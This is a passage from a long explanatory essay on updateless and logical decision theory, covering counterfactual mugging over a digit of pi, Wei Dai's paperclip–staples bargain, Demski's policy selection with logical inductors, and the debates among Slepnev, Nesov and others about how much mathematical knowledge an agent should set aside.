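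Many policies are simple. One is to take the act with the highest expected value at the later prices, as the unsuccessful agent did. Another is to pay Omega whatever those prices are, and a third is to name whichever parity they favour. At an early stage, when "odd" and "even" both cost about 50 cents, always paying looks best in the mugging. Naming the favoured parity looks best in a straight bet on the digit, because the prices will reflect the answer by the time the agent speaks. Slepnev's agent makes the same choices, but here the odds come from a market instead of the agent's creators.

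The second rule addresses the first of Garrabrant's two obstacles. Suppose an agent can take 5 or 10, and a trader with most of the market's wealth bets that taking the 10 would bring nothing. The bet is conditional on the agent taking the 10, so it is cancelled if the agent takes the 5. The agent trusts the market's prices and takes the 5 each time, so the trader never loses money and the mistake lasts forever. An agent that occasionally picks a policy at random will sometimes take the 10, and the trader will then lose money.

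Random trials cause a problem when a predictor cannot predict them, because the predictor's response then does not depend on the trial, and the agent learns that its choice does not affect what others expect of it. Demski's agent decides whether to explore using a calculation that is unpredictable at stage f(n) but predictable later. A predictor that runs for longer can predict the trial and respond as it would to a deliberate choice, so the early market can learn that Omega rewards agents who pay.

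The policy that looks best is often one whose value the market has overestimated, especially if the list contains many untested policies. Traders can profit by betting against such policies, but only if they have time to examine them. Demski therefore lets the list grow slowly. He thinks a suitable growth rate exists but did not work it out.

Christiano asked how policy selection differed from UDT2, Wei Dai's proposal that an agent should choose which program to become. Demski replied that policy selection has a precise definition. It is also only "mostly updateless", and f sets how updateless it is. He did not expect it to succeed on any problem where UDT2 should fail.

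### How early is early enough

Demski claims that policy selection learns to pay in the mugging as long as the market at stage f(n) can't calculate the digit. The agent chooses a policy that pays if the market hasn't determined the digit by that stage, and one that refuses if the market has already found that the digit is even. It doesn't matter how easily the market can calculate the digit at stage n, because the agent has already chosen its policy by then.

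Some made-up figures for the market's speed show how much depends on f. Suppose that finding the 10,000th digit takes 10,000 steps, and that by stage m the market has settled every question that takes up to m³ steps. It has then settled the digit by stage 22, since 21³ is 9,261 and 22³ is 10,648. If Omega offers a game on this digit as problem 1, problem 2 and so on, the agent stops paying when f(n) reaches 22.

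| f(n) | First problem in which the market knows the digit when it chooses the policy |
|---|---|
| Square root of n | 484 |
| Logarithm of n to base 2 | 4,194,304 |
| Logarithm of that logarithm | A number with about 1.26 million digits |

If f keeps growing, the early stage eventually comes late enough for the market to have computed any fixed digit, and the agent stops paying. Demski's claim about the long run applies when the digits get harder as n increases. Suppose problem n concerns the nth digit, which takes about n steps to compute. With a logarithmic f, the early stage for problem 1,000,000 is 19, by which point the market has run only 6,859 of the roughly one million steps needed. With a square-root f, it would have run a billion steps.

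These figures also depend on which traders the market has to resist. To simplify the analysis, Demski allows them exponential time. If that means about 2^m steps at stage m, a logarithmic f gives them roughly n steps, which may be enough to find the nth digit. The agent would then need an f that grows more slowly than a logarithm.

Because the first rule takes a whole block of problems into account, an agent that plays a different digit in each might be willing to pay for another reason. Even if the early market's prices identified every digit from the 8,192nd to the 16,383rd, they might not identify which one the agent was about to play, and paying would still look good on average. This uncertainty is about the agent's position in the block, as with the agent that averages over a series. A test of whether policy selection can set aside a mathematical fact must therefore use the same digit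 throughout the block.

A slower f lets the agent pay in more cases, but makes it choose its policy with less developed beliefs. In the comments on the post, Armstrong asked whether the agent could look for muggings at the start and decide then what to do about them. Demski answered that the initial prices would not be good enough to recognise one. He called the method "just a dirty trick" and gave no rule for choosing f.

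### Weaker predictors and a troll

Policy selection also helps when the agent can calculate what a predictor has done. In Newcomb's problem, a standard puzzle in decision theory, a predictor fills a closed box with money only if it expects the agent to take that box and leave a second, smaller prize behind. Suppose the predictor has less computing power than the agent. An agent that works out the contents of the box before choosing will always take both prizes, and the predictor can learn this pattern and leave the box empty. If the agent instead chooses its policy early enough that the predictor can reproduce the whole calculation, the best policy is to take only the box, because the predictor will foresee this and fill it.

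A slow f does not help in every problem. In Troll Bridge, an agent gets 5 for staying put and 10 for crossing a bridge, but if it crosses as a random experiment, a troll destroys the bridge and the agent gets 0. If the early market had a proof that crossing yields 0, the agent would cross only as an experiment, so crossing would yield 0. The agent can follow this argument, so it can prove that if such a proof exists, crossing yields 0. By Löb's theorem, a theory that proves a sentence is true if provable also proves the sentence. The agent therefore concludes that crossing yields 0, and stays put.

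For any f that keeps growing, the early market will eventually find this argument. Demski had not checked the proof in detail, and Christiano doubted that it worked. If the proof does work, an agent can come to believe something false about a policy just because it would never choose that policy deliberately. An agent that formed such a false belief about handing over a universe would never discover its mistake.

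### Early choices on both sides of a bargain

We can apply Demski's method to paperclips and staples, though his post does not discuss them. Suppose both of Dai's maximizers choose their policies while the price of "the millionth digit is odd" is near 50 cents, and each expects the other to choose as it does. Swapping then looks far better to each than keeping what it gets, so both adopt the policy of handing it over. The paperclip maximizer follows this policy after finding that the digit is odd.

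If either agent chooses too late, the deal fails. A paperclip maximizer that already knows the digit keeps its universe. A staples maximizer that chose early and could foresee this would have no reason to be generous in the even world, so it would keep its universe too. With the same invented market speed as before, and a million steps for the millionth digit, an agent with a square-root f knows the digit from problem 10,000 onwards, while one with a logarithmic f doesn't learn it until problem 2^100, or about 10^30. Between those problems, only the agent with the logarithmic f chooses without knowing the digit. Demski expected games between such agents to change dramatically when they use different versions of f, but did not know how they would turn out.

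Early selection makes it easier to predict what the absent partner would do. Once one knows that the digit is odd, it is unclear how the staples maximizer would act if the digit were even. But if the staples maximizer's program selects a policy using prices that don't yet reflect the digit, it selects the same policy whether the digit is odd or even. The paperclip maximizer can run that part of the program and see the result. If the policy is to hand over any universe the staples maximizer controls, no further counterlogical question arises. A policy that depended on later prices would bring the problem back, because those prices would reflect that the digit is odd.

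The partners still need reason to think that their choices are connected. At even odds, as calculated earlier, handing over is the better policy if it raises the other side's probability of handing over by more than 10^−10. An early market's prices can hardly be that accurate. If they wrongly implied an increase of one in a million, handing over would appear to gain about 5 × 10^13 paperclips, far more than the 5 × 10^9 expected from keeping. A slight error in the early prices could therefore make the agent give away a universe for nothing, or refuse a swap that would have worked.

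An agent may also learn too much without doing any arithmetic. Demski describes an agent whose creator runs it only if it will predictably plant flowers, which the agent would rather not do but prefers to never existing. An agent using policy selection can plant them if it chooses its policy before it knows that it exists. This fails if its axioms or sense data reveal its existence from the start. The paperclip maximizer is in a similar position, because Omega gives it control only if the digit is odd. If the early market's data include who controls the universe, they reveal the digit at once, even if f is slow.

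### A policy that the agent cannot reconsider

The mugging was meant to show that an updateful agent would want to change how it makes decisions. Testing whether policy selection avoids this requires considering an agent that makes several choices over time. Demski suggests selecting a single policy at the start and applying it to everything the agent later observes, including the prices of an inductor that keeps running. He sets aside cases where the agent would rewrite itself only to run faster, or because Omega pays it to.

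He thinks such a policy would probably not replace itself with another of similar speed, because it could use the inductor to predict what the other policy would do and then do the same. This would be a form of reflective consistency, but he did not prove it, and the argument requires limits on how long policies may run.

Demski thought even a proof might not be satisfactory, because the agent is stuck with its first choice. A clever policy may consider whether other policies would do better and copy them, but nothing guarantees that it will, or that it will do so sensibly. Ideally, an agent could keep thinking about which policy to use and still not want to replace its way of deciding, but Demski thought policy selection was unlikely to produce such an agent. The paperclip maximizer's willingness to honour the swap thus depends on its having no chance to choose another policy after it learns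 the digit.

Demski later returned to the conditions under which agents "tile", or keep their properties over time. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) explain that earlier work concentrated on agents that must prove their actions meet some standard, and that Löb's theorem was a serious obstacle for them. Armstrong had observed that agents who reason with probabilities do not face this obstacle, but he did not show that they would tile. Demski and colleagues sketch basic tiling results for agents that maximise expected utility, including several versions of updateless decision theory.

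## Whether to honour the deal after computing the digit

Under policy selection, the paperclip maximizer goes through with the swap because it cannot choose again once it knows the digit. An agent that can choose again needs a reason to honour the deal. Slepnev offered one in 2012, first in the discussion of *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty* and then in *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* His argument concerns the mugging, which he considered equivalent to Dai's bargain.

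### Writing a successor

Slepnev imagines an AI that cannot calculate the millionth digit of pi. It has to write a successor program that will face the mugging in its place, with as much computing power as the successor needs. The AI receives whatever the successor wins and bears whatever it loses.

1. An agent with a good decision theory always does what it would have committed itself to doing in advance.
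2. Writing a successor is a way of making such a commitment, so we can ask which successor the agent would write.
3. For the mugging, the AI has only one thing to decide, which is whether the successor pays if Omega asks.
4. A successor that pays earns the AI $10,000 if the digit is odd and costs it $100 if the digit is even. Writing one is therefore the same as taking a bet on the digit at those stakes, and writing one that refuses is the same as declining the bet.
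5. The AI gives each parity a probability of one half, so it values the bet at $4,950 and writes a successor that pays.
6. By the first step, the AI should also pay if it meets Omega itself, even after calculating that the digit is even.

The successor may have to pay even when the digit looks as obvious to it as 2 + 2 = 4. Slepnev found this conclusion startling, and he acknowledged that the argument might show only that probabilities are a strange way to represent logical uncertainty. But an AI that avoided the conclusion by refusing to bet on digits would turn down a chance to win $10,000 at the risk of losing $100, on a question where it has no reason to favour either answer.

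Critics have more often rejected the first step. Functional decision theory, a close relative of updateless decision theory, also tells agents to act as they would have wanted to commit themselves to act. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz calls its recommendations insane in several cases. One is a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, where the agent can see both prizes but, according to the theory, should still leave the smaller one. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* describes an impasse in which critics such as the philosopher William MacAskill find this kind of recommendation extremely implausible, defenders on LessWrong insist that it makes sense, and neither side will give up its intuitions.

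The usual defence of the first step is that agents who follow it do better on average. In the mugging, however, the average includes the case in which the digit is odd, and the dispute is about whether an agent should still care about that case. A supporter can reply that anyone who studies these problems is deciding how to handle them before knowing whether the digit is odd or even. That is a good reason to build a successor that pays, but a weaker reason for an agent to pay if nobody built it to do so and it first hears of the game after calculating the digit.

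Participants in both discussions noticed this gap. One commenter on Dai's post concluded that a builder with the right computational limits would have made the paperclip maximizer accept the deal, which leaves open what it should do if it had no such builder. In the discussion of Slepnev's post, another participant said that a logical prior is very likely the right answer if we ask what kind of AI to write, but that Dai was asking which decision theory he himself should follow, which seemed much harder. Someone also asked whether there was a proof that doing what one would have committed to always beats the alternatives. There can't be one without restrictions, because an agent could be in a universe where making commitments leads to punishment.

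A commenter on Demski's *Two Types of Updatelessness* defended the first step by appealing to reflective consistency. If an agent maximises ordinary expected utility and can rewrite itself today, it will become an agent that pays in a mugging tomorrow, so an AI that can modify itself will soon abandon a theory that recommends refusing. Demski replied that reflective consistency might be incompatible with logical uncertainty, in which case it would have to be abandoned, and people would need another way to get what they had wanted from it. The commenter was also predicting what AIs will do if they learn of the game early enough to change themselves, but in Nesov's original mugging the agent gets no advance notice.

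The successor argument is harder to apply to Dai's bargain than Slepnev's equivalence implies. In the mugging, Omega's terms are fixed, so the AI is choosing whether to take a bet. In Dai's bargain, if the two maximizers each write a successor before they know the digit, what each gets depends on what the other writes. As calculated earlier, a successor that keeps the universe is worth 5 × 10^9 more paperclips at even odds than one that hands it over, whatever the staples maximizer's successor does. The paperclip maximizer should therefore write a successor that hands over the universe only if the two choices are connected, for example because each side can read the other's program.

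### Where an agent is and what exists

Nesov, who had devised the mugging with a digit of pi, objected to the first step on other grounds. An agent that relies on commitments has to exist early enough to make them and has to plan for later events in detail. He preferred to have the parties to a plan coordinate in the present by setting aside whatever distinguishes them and choosing a joint strategy from what they all know. Each then applies the strategy to its own position. In the original mugging, the player who sees heads and the player who sees tails both set aside the result of the toss, and their joint strategy is to pay on tails.

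Coordination requires the parties to ignore less information than commitment does, because they can use anything they all know now, even if none of them knew it when they could still commit. Both of Dai's maximizers can calculate the digit, so they can use it to choose their joint strategy. From the digit, they know that the paperclip maximizer's universe is the only possible one. The staples maximizer has nothing to offer there, so the paperclip maximizer keeps everything.

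This objection relies on a distinction between observations, which can show an agent where it is among the worlds that exist, and mathematical facts, which can show it which worlds exist. The player who sees tails learns which of two possible worlds it is in, but both worlds still count when it evaluates a policy, and paying is still good across the two. The player who calculates an even digit learns that there was never a world with an odd one, so the $10,000 there is worth nothing.

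A participant in the discussion of Slepnev's post explained the distinction using boxes and calculators. In a large enough collection of possible worlds, a given sealed box is full in some and empty in others, so you learn which of them you might be in by opening it. Working calculators show the same digit of pi in all of those worlds, so when you read the display you learn something about the whole collection. An updateless agent normally works with a fixed collection and uses observations only to find its place in it. A mathematical discovery changes the collection and therefore the value of every strategy. The participant compared this to learning more about one's own values, and thought the answer to the puzzle was probably not to pay.

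Another participant saw no reason to treat the two kinds of uncertainty differently, because it is easy to turn one into the other. Suppose a safe contains some fact about the world and its combination is the answer to a mathematical problem. Not knowing what is in the safe, which is ordinary ignorance, then feels exactly like not knowing the answer. Someone replied that the example shows logical uncertainty is like uncertainty about the state of the worlds in the collection, but updateless reasoning was designed for uncertainty about one's place among them.

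The distinction also depends on which worlds the collection includes. If there is a single universe and the coin is deterministic, a player who sees tails learns that the heads world doesn't exist either. Nesov's first mugging came close to this, because its coin lands the same way almost everywhere. If the heads world still counts there because it is consistent, the objection to the digit must be that a world with a different digit is inconsistent. Yet the AI that writes the successor can't tell which parity is inconsistent. The objection is also hard to reconcile with Nesov's earlier *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty*, which treats the contrast between coin and digit as a mistake.

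A participant who favoured the swap tested Nesov's position with a version of the successor problem. Omega explains the bargain before the paperclip maximizer can calculate the digit, and lets it replace itself with an agent that will hand over the universe. Nesov first wondered what a replacement would achieve if the agent could make the same decision later. He could think of two uses: an agent might expect to have less computing power later and want to simplify its future choices, or it might need to show a commitment to others who couldn't follow its more complicated reasoning. Neither applied, because the agent would have more computing power later and the question was only whether it should accept the offer. Nesov changed his mind more than once, and neither he nor the other participant was sure of the right decision by the end.

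### A successor that looks at the digit

Nesov also questioned the third step, in which the AI chooses only whether the successor pays. Because the successor will be able to calculate the digit, the AI can write a strategy that depends on the digit even if the AI doesn't know it, just as a traveller can plan to take an umbrella if it rains.

A participant called Tyrrell answered that this makes no difference here, because Omega asks for money only if the digit is even. A successor could respond to the two parities in four ways, but it could respond to a request in only two.

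| Successor's rule | If Omega asks | Value to the AI beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Pay at either parity | Pays | $4,950 |
| Pay only if the digit is even | Pays | $4,950 |
| Pay only if the digit is odd | Refuses | $0 |
| Never pay | Refuses | $0 |

Nesov accepted that there was only one decision to make, but now thought the successor should refuse. A successor that has been asked knows, without calculating anything, that the digit is even and that paying will therefore bring no reward. Slepnev at first conceded that this refuted his argument, then withdrew the concession. He was right to withdraw it, because the AI has not been asked when it writes the successor. The AI can foresee that a successor that has been asked will know the digit, and the values in the table already account for that.

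Nesov also came to think the matter was less simple. The successor can learn something from its situation about the value of the other branch of its strategy. Updateless decision theory had so far used observations only to locate an agent, and he did not know how it should handle an observation that also carried mathematical information.

Tyrrell's answer depends on how Omega judges the successor. If Omega tests it with a false message, a successor that can check the digit can pay in the test and refuse a real request. As shown earlier, this is worth slightly more than always paying. The third step therefore holds only if Omega's method prevents the successor from telling a test from a real request.

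A commenter on *Two Types of Updatelessness* wrote the mugging as a pair of programs to see whether an agent would pay without being told to. The agent searches only short proofs, while Omega can search medium-length ones, which are enough to simulate the agent. Determining the digit takes a long proof. If the digit is odd, Omega pays if it finds a medium-length proof that the agent would pay if the digit were even. The agent looks for proofs of what each choice earns at each parity, adds the two amounts and takes the choice with the higher total. It can prove that paying earns −$100 at one parity and $10,000 at the other, for a total of $9,900. It finds no higher total for refusing, so it pays.

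The commenter saw a serious flaw in this result. The agent doesn't know, as we do, that the digit is hard to settle. Suppose a medium-length proof could show that the digit was odd. Omega could then prove that any agent would pay if the digit were even, because that premise would be provably false, and Omega would reward everyone. Refusing would earn $10,000, compared with $9,900 for paying. The agent cannot rule this out with short proofs, so it pays only because it cannot work out what refusing would earn.

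Another participant suggested that an agent with a logical inductor could guess from experience that a digit was hard to compute. The commenter agreed that this might work. The agent could then spend a small, fixed amount of time choosing a successor, then run it, which is close to what policy selection does. This would turn Slepnev's argument into a practical procedure, but a successor chosen so quickly might be very bad.

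### Gains at every digit and gains at one

Two participants in the exchange about Dai's bargain noticed that it resembles the version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent has more computing power than the predictor. In both problems, the agent does worse because it uses too much information. They found the right decision clearer in Newcomb's problem, and Demski's distinction between two types of updatelessness helps explain why.

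With the usual prizes, an agent that chooses early to take only the larger box gets $1,000,000, while one that first works out what the weaker predictor has done finds that box empty and gets $1,000. Demski calls the early choice all-upside updatelessness, because the agent gains in the same situation in which it chooses. Counterfactual mugging involves what he calls mixed-upside updatelessness, because the player who pays loses $100 and the gain goes to another possible self, who the player no longer believes exists.

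A commenter thought that the gains go to a different possible self in both cases. An agent facing an empty box would not be facing it if it were the kind that takes only one box, whereas a player whom Omega asks for $100 exists whether or not it pays. Demski agreed and restated his distinction in terms of commitments: a commitment in an all-upside case rules out some possibilities in a way that is certain to be an improvement, while a commitment in a mixed-upside case is a gamble.

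The difference matters more when the uncertainty is mathematical. Whether a gamble is worth taking depends on the odds, and Demski finds it confusing to ask what an agent's real prior over mathematical facts is. Two agents in the mugging could differ only in the odds they started from and disagree about whether to pay, with no obvious way to settle who was right. They would still agree on taking only one box in Newcomb's problem, because the advantage of doing so does not depend on those odds.

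Both bargains over the digit of pi are of the mixed kind, as shown by comparing how one party fares under the deal if the digit is even and if it is odd. The paperclip maximizer's row assumes that the staples maximizer reciprocates.

| Party | Change if the digit is even | Change if the digit is odd |
|---|---|---|
| Player who pays in the mugging | −$100 | +$10,000 |
| Paperclip maximizer that swaps | +10^20 paperclips | −10^10 paperclips |

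The staples maximizer's position mirrors the paperclip maximizer's, so whether the digit is odd or even, one of them gains from the deal and the other loses. Handing over only part of the universe would reduce the loss, but the agent in control would still give something up and get nothing back, given the digit's actual value.

Demski observed that one can build decision theories that succeed in all-upside cases and fail in mixed ones, but thought it unlikely that any natural theory would do the reverse. Policy selection handles both kinds of case, within limits. Demski suggested that two mechanisms might be better, one that does perfectly in all-upside cases and another with a weaker guarantee for mixed ones. An agent with only the first mechanism would take one box in Newcomb's problem and refuse both bargains. Success in all-upside cases is therefore little evidence that an agent should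 also honour a deal with a partner it has proved impossible.

### A game in which both parities pay

Some writers have tried to support paying in the mugging with a related game, the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma, in which paying is better however the coin lands. The game appeared on LessWrong in 2019, and a version with a logical coin followed in 2020. In the later version, Omega tells you whether the 10,000th digit of pi is odd or even and asks for $100 either way. It then gives you $10,000 if it predicts that you would have paid after hearing the opposite parity.

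| Player's policy | If the digit is even | If the digit is odd |
|---|---|---|
| Always pay | +$9,900 | +$9,900 |
| Never pay | $0 | $0 |
| Pay only on hearing "even" | −$100 | +$10,000 |
| Pay only on hearing "odd" | +$10,000 | −$100 |

Whether the digit is even or odd, a player who always pays gets $9,900 and one who never pays gets nothing. An updateful player who considers only the effects of paying never pays. On hearing "even", it reasons that its reward depends on what it would have done on hearing "odd", which paying now cannot change, so it saves $100 by refusing. It would reason the same way on hearing "odd". Supporters of paying conclude that an agent should not consider only the case it finds itself in, and some apply this conclusion to the mugging too.

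The reward at each parity depends on whether the player would have paid at the other, as the last two rows of the table show. A player who pays only on hearing "even" hands over $100 at an even digit and gets nothing back. A commenter on *The Refined Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma* did not see how counterfactual worlds came into it, because the original game looked just like an offer of $10,000 for $100. The dilemma is between the player's responses at the two parities. At each parity, the player would prefer to refuse if it would have paid at the other, but if it refuses at both, it gets nothing.

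The commenter still has a point, because the dilemma is, in Demski's terms, an all-upside case and can't show that an agent should accept a loss at the actual digit. Suppose a player's two responses are so closely linked that paying on one message is strong evidence that it would have paid on the other. An evidential decision theorist who has heard "even" will then pay because it expects to gain $9,900 at the actual digit, and it gives no weight to a world with an odd digit. By the same reasoning, it will refuse in the mugging, where its payment is evidence only of a reward that doesn't exist. Someone can therefore accept the dilemma's lesson, that ignoring one's response in the other case can be costly, without paying in the mugging.

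The version with a logical coin has a further weakness. To give Omega something definite to predict, it assumes that Omega works out how you would respond to the false message. But a player who can calculate the digit will recognise that message as false. Such a player can refuse when the message is true and pay when it is false, and so get $10,000 whether the digit is even or odd, without handing over anything. Always paying gives the best result only for players who cannot check the digit before they answer, or who respond the same way to true and false messages.

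Dai's bargain could be changed so that both maximizers gain from a swap whether the digit is even or odd. Each would control a universe in either case, and each universe would be better suited to the other's goal. But both maximizers would then exist whatever the digit was, so this would be an ordinary acausal trade with a real partner.

### Ignoring the answer and doubting it

An agent can still honour the deal after computing the digit if it leaves the result out when it evaluates its policy, as Slepnev's agent does. It can also take the result into account and still think the deal worthwhile because the calculation might be wrong.

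An updateless agent still knows the digit after computing it. Martín Soto explains in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* that such an agent may well let its acts depend on later information if its original odds favour doing so. Slepnev's agent, for example, uses the digit in a straight bet but ignores it in the mugging.

An agent of the second kind doubts its own reasoning. One commenter on Dai's post interpreted Nesov as having this kind of doubt, giving no weight to worlds where mathematics doesn't work, but a tiny weight to worlds where it does work and his own confusion, or a malicious universe, makes him think otherwise. The commenter added that an AI with faulty hardware must be able to reason about a mathematics that differs from its own mistaken conclusions. Such an agent thinks the partner might really exist, in which case the calculation that seemed to rule it out contains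 an error.

The effect of this doubt depends on the payoffs, as the break-even odds do. Suppose the paperclip maximizer has calculated that the digit is odd, gives a probability of 10^−6 to its being even, and does not yet know who controls the universe. It expects 10^−6 × 10^20, or 10^14, paperclips if both sides would swap and just under 10^10 if both would keep what they get, so swapping is still about 10,000 times better. In the mugging, a player who has calculated that the digit is even, with the same doubt, expects to gain one cent from the chance that it is odd and to lose almost $100 otherwise, so the player refuses.

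The doubt shrinks as the agent checks its work. Suppose each check gives the wrong parity one time in a thousand, errors are independent, and all the checks agree.

| Agreeing checks | Probability that they are wrong | Value of paying in the mugging | Paperclips expected from swapping | Paperclips expected from keeping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 (no information) | $4,950 | 5 × 10^19 | 5 × 10^9 |
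| 1 | 10^−3 | −$90 | 10^17 | 10^10 |
| 2 | 10^−6 | −$99.99 | 10^14 | 10^10 |
| 3 | 10^−9 | −$100 | 10^11 | 10^10 |
| 4 | 10^−12 | −$100 | 10^8 | 10^10 |

After one check of the digit, the agent would refuse to pay in the mugging, but it would still make the swap after three checks and refuse only after the fourth. In practice, the checks could share a fault that keeps the agent's doubt above 10^−10 however many it runs. If the paperclip maximizer valued paperclips by the square root of their number, it would keep its universe after only two checks, when swapping would be worth 10^4 and keeping 10^5.

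These figures apply only if the agent evaluates its policy without considering whether it is in control. Being in control reveals the digit, so an agent that updates on it reduces its doubt from 10^−6 to zero and no longer has a reason to swap. In the mugging, being asked for $100 has the same effect.

To base the swap on doubt about the digit alone, the paperclip maximizer would have to accept its calculator's result and ignore the fact that it controls the universe. That is hard to justify from the evidence, because being given control by a reliable Omega is better evidence about the digit than a calculator that is wrong once in a million times.

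## How much mathematical knowledge to set aside

An agent that swaps universes after calculating the millionth digit of pi judges the deal by what it knew before the calculation. In *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty*, Dai asked how much mathematical knowledge an agent should set aside in this way. If the paperclip maximizer has to honour a deal it would have made without knowing the millionth digit, perhaps it also has to honour deals it would have made without knowing that the first digit is odd, or that 1 + 1 = 2.

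Very little doubt about mathematics is enough to make some of these deals attractive. Suppose a staples maximizer would control a universe suited to paperclips only if 1 + 1 were 3, with the same payoffs as in Dai's story. The paperclip maximizer gains from a swap at any probability above about 10^−10, so it would favour the deal if it judged from a viewpoint early enough to give the false sum a one-in-a-billion chance. If the impossible partner had more to offer, an even lower probability would be enough.

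### Whose ignorance counts

One commenter on Dai's post suggested starting from what is known at the first moment when someone can make a fully general commitment on the agent's behalf. For an AI, this is when its programmer writes it. A programmer who knows the first digit of pi but not the millionth would build an AI that honours deals over the millionth digit, but not over the first digit or over 1 + 1, which every programmer knows. Slepnev's later agent, which inherits its weights from its creators, follows much the same rule.

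The rule gives a sensible answer in each of Dai's cases, but the answer depends on what the programmer happens to know. The millionth digit of pi is easy to look up, and a programmer who did so before starting work would build an AI that refuses the swap. Two maximizers with different programmers might also start from different knowledge, and then the deal could fail.

Another participant thought the answer depended on how Omega chooses the digit. If Omega uses a quantum coin to pick a position between 1 and 84 and then checks that digit of pi, the agent should cooperate. Exactly 42 of the first 84 digits are odd, counting the initial 3, so even someone who knows them all has a 50% chance of being in control. But picking the position at random makes the result an ordinary chance event, so Dai's question about a fixed digit remains open.

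### Earlier viewpoints and wilder beliefs

Demski faced the same choice in policy selection. An agent that uses an earlier stage of the logical inductor can pay in more muggings, but the inductor has then ruled out fewer falsehoods of every kind, so the agent must also accept what Demski called "crazier possibilities". He considered this a real trade-off. A decision problem looks different at each level of processing power, and he thought none of these views was the correct one. He would have been surprised to find a principled stopping point, but also surprised if nothing formal could be said about where to stop.

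In the comments, Richard Ngo asked why an even earlier stage could not decide how to use the early one. With the logarithmic rule used above, problem 1,000,000 has early stage 19, and the logarithm of 19 rounds down to 4, so beliefs from stage 4 would determine how the agent uses beliefs from stage 19. Demski replied that it seemed better in principle to respect human intuitions about which facts to set aside. An AI that starts too early can give up control to "entities which we don't think of as existing", while one that starts too late can miss out on cooperation with similar agents elsewhere.

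But Dai's staples maximizer is already such an entity to anyone who knows that the millionth digit is odd. The warning therefore applies to the original bargain as well as the one over 1 + 1, and people's intuitions about the original are divided. Martín Soto, who had worked with Demski on these problems, added that further levels of delegation would not remove the trade-off, because they protect better against learning too much but leave the first decision to a sillier agent.

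Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) illustrates how a wild possibility can determine what an agent using updateless decision theory (UDT) should do. An agent on Earth started out with a 50% probability of ending up in Lizard World, where the lizards value updateful behaviour for its own sake and richly reward anyone whose policy is updateful everywhere else. On Earth, the policy of paying in Nesov's mugging is worth $4,950, so at even odds the agent should refuse to pay if the lizards offer more than that. If Lizard World had a probability of one in a thousand, the lizards would have to offer about $5 million to make refusing the better policy.

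Lizard World has the same structure as the No-mega objection to Nesov's original problem, but Demski uses it to make a point about learning. An agent needs to start with a broad range of possibilities to find out what sort of world it is in. An updateful agent forgets about the lizards once it finds itself on Earth, whereas an updateless one keeps weighing their reward. The claim that updateless agents pay in muggings therefore assumes that nothing else in their starting beliefs outweighs the reason to pay.

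### Delegating to a better mathematician

In *Logical Updatelessness as a Robust Delegation Problem* (2017), Garrabrant traced the difficulty to the relation between the early agent and the later one. He compared it to the problem of a limited agent having to direct a more powerful one, as when a person designs an AI. The limited agent starts in control because it does the designing, but it may not be able to keep it.

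This problem does not arise for a coin toss in the usual models, which assume that the agent knows all the consequences of its beliefs from the start. The later agent has seen more but is no better at reasoning. The early agent can write out a complete policy, such as "pay on tails", and the later one can follow it without thinking.

When the agent also learns mathematics, the early agent can't write out a response to everything it might prove. Ten yes-or-no mathematical questions have 1,024 possible combinations of answers, and with two acts to choose from for each combination, there are 2^1,024 policies, a number with 309 digits. The early agent instead has to choose a complicated program whose reasoning it can't follow. Garrabrant claims that setting aside observations is easy because the agent hands control to a simple policy it understands, but that mathematics is hard to set aside because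 the agent must hand control to something more powerful that it doesn't understand. To avoid conflict between its earlier and later selves, the agent needs one set of instructions that is simple enough for the early self to understand and that the later self will still use all its power to carry out.

The early agent may be able to keep its instructions short. *Predictable Exploration* suggests that it could gain a lot by making policies about only a few key beliefs, although it is not clear what a sensibly small set would be. In the two bargains over pi, only the belief about one digit's parity matters, so there are four policies. But the early agent must still recognise that this belief is the relevant one.

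Delegation also limits how early the starting viewpoint can be, because the early agent has to be able to tell which program would serve it best. To see that the swap is a good deal, it must compare 5 × 10^19 paperclips with 5 × 10^9, and an agent that is seriously unsure whether 1 + 1 = 2 can't rely on that comparison. The argument for honouring a deal made in that state uses the arithmetic that the agent is supposed to set aside. This is a reason not to set aside the knowledge that 1 + 1 = 2, but it doesn't rule out setting aside the first digit of pi, because an agent can compare the two numbers without knowing anything about pi.

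### A clue that the predictor leaves alone

An agent can sometimes learn more before it fixes its policy without losing anything. *Doubts about Updatelessness* (2018) gives an example with two bits. A predictor gives the agent $2 if the second bit is 1, provided that the agent would have paid $1 if that bit had been 0. The first bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the second matches it 75% of the time. The agent may look at the first bit before it chooses a policy.

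An agent that ignores the clue and always pays can expect 0.5 × $2 − 0.5 × $1, or $0.50. If the clue is 1, paying is worth 0.75 × $2 − 0.25 × $1, or $1.25. If the clue is 0, paying is worth 0.25 × $2 − 0.75 × $1, or −$0.25. An agent that pays only when the clue is 1 therefore expects half of $1.25, or $0.625.

This works only if the predictor imagines the same clue that the agent actually saw. When the second bit is 1, the predictor has to work out what the agent would do if that bit were 0. If the predictor always imagines that the clue is 0 as well, the agent's reward depends on what it would do on seeing a 0, even when it has actually seen a 1.

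| Policy | Predictor keeps the actual clue | Predictor always imagines a clue of 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Always pay | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| Pay only if the clue is 1 | $0.625 | −$0.125 |
| Pay only if the clue is 0 | −$0.125 | $0.625 |
| Never pay | $0 | $0 |

Paying only when the clue is 0 is the best policy in the last column, but an agent that looks at the clue first won't choose it. If it sees a 0, it gives the second bit only a 25% chance of being 1, so it expects to lose 25 cents by paying. If it sees a 1, it can't gain anything by paying. It refuses in both cases and gets nothing, so it should have chosen its policy before looking.

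The post generalises the example to show that if the reward depends only on what the agent would do given the actual clue, the agent never loses by using the clue, for the same reason that free information never hurts in ordinary decisions. An agent should therefore learn as much as it can about whatever stays the same in the predictor's imagined case before choosing its policy. The proof uses ordinary probability, so it doesn't quite cover a logical inductor.

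A mathematical example shows how much knowledge the agent should set aside. Suppose the logical coin is whether a certain number N, close to 10^100, is prime. Omega gives you $10,000 if N is prime, provided that you would pay $100 if it were not. At the usual estimate of 1 in 230, the policy of paying loses about $56 on average. If you see that N ends in 7, the chance that it is prime rises to about 1 in 92, because primes of this size can end only in 1, 3, 7 or 9. The policy then gains nearly $10 on average. Some numbers ending in 7 are prime and others are not, so Omega can keep the last digit fixed when it imagines the other case. If you then found that N was divisible by 3, Omega could not keep that fact while imagining that N was prime. A player who wants to honour the deal has to set aside knowledge of this second kind.

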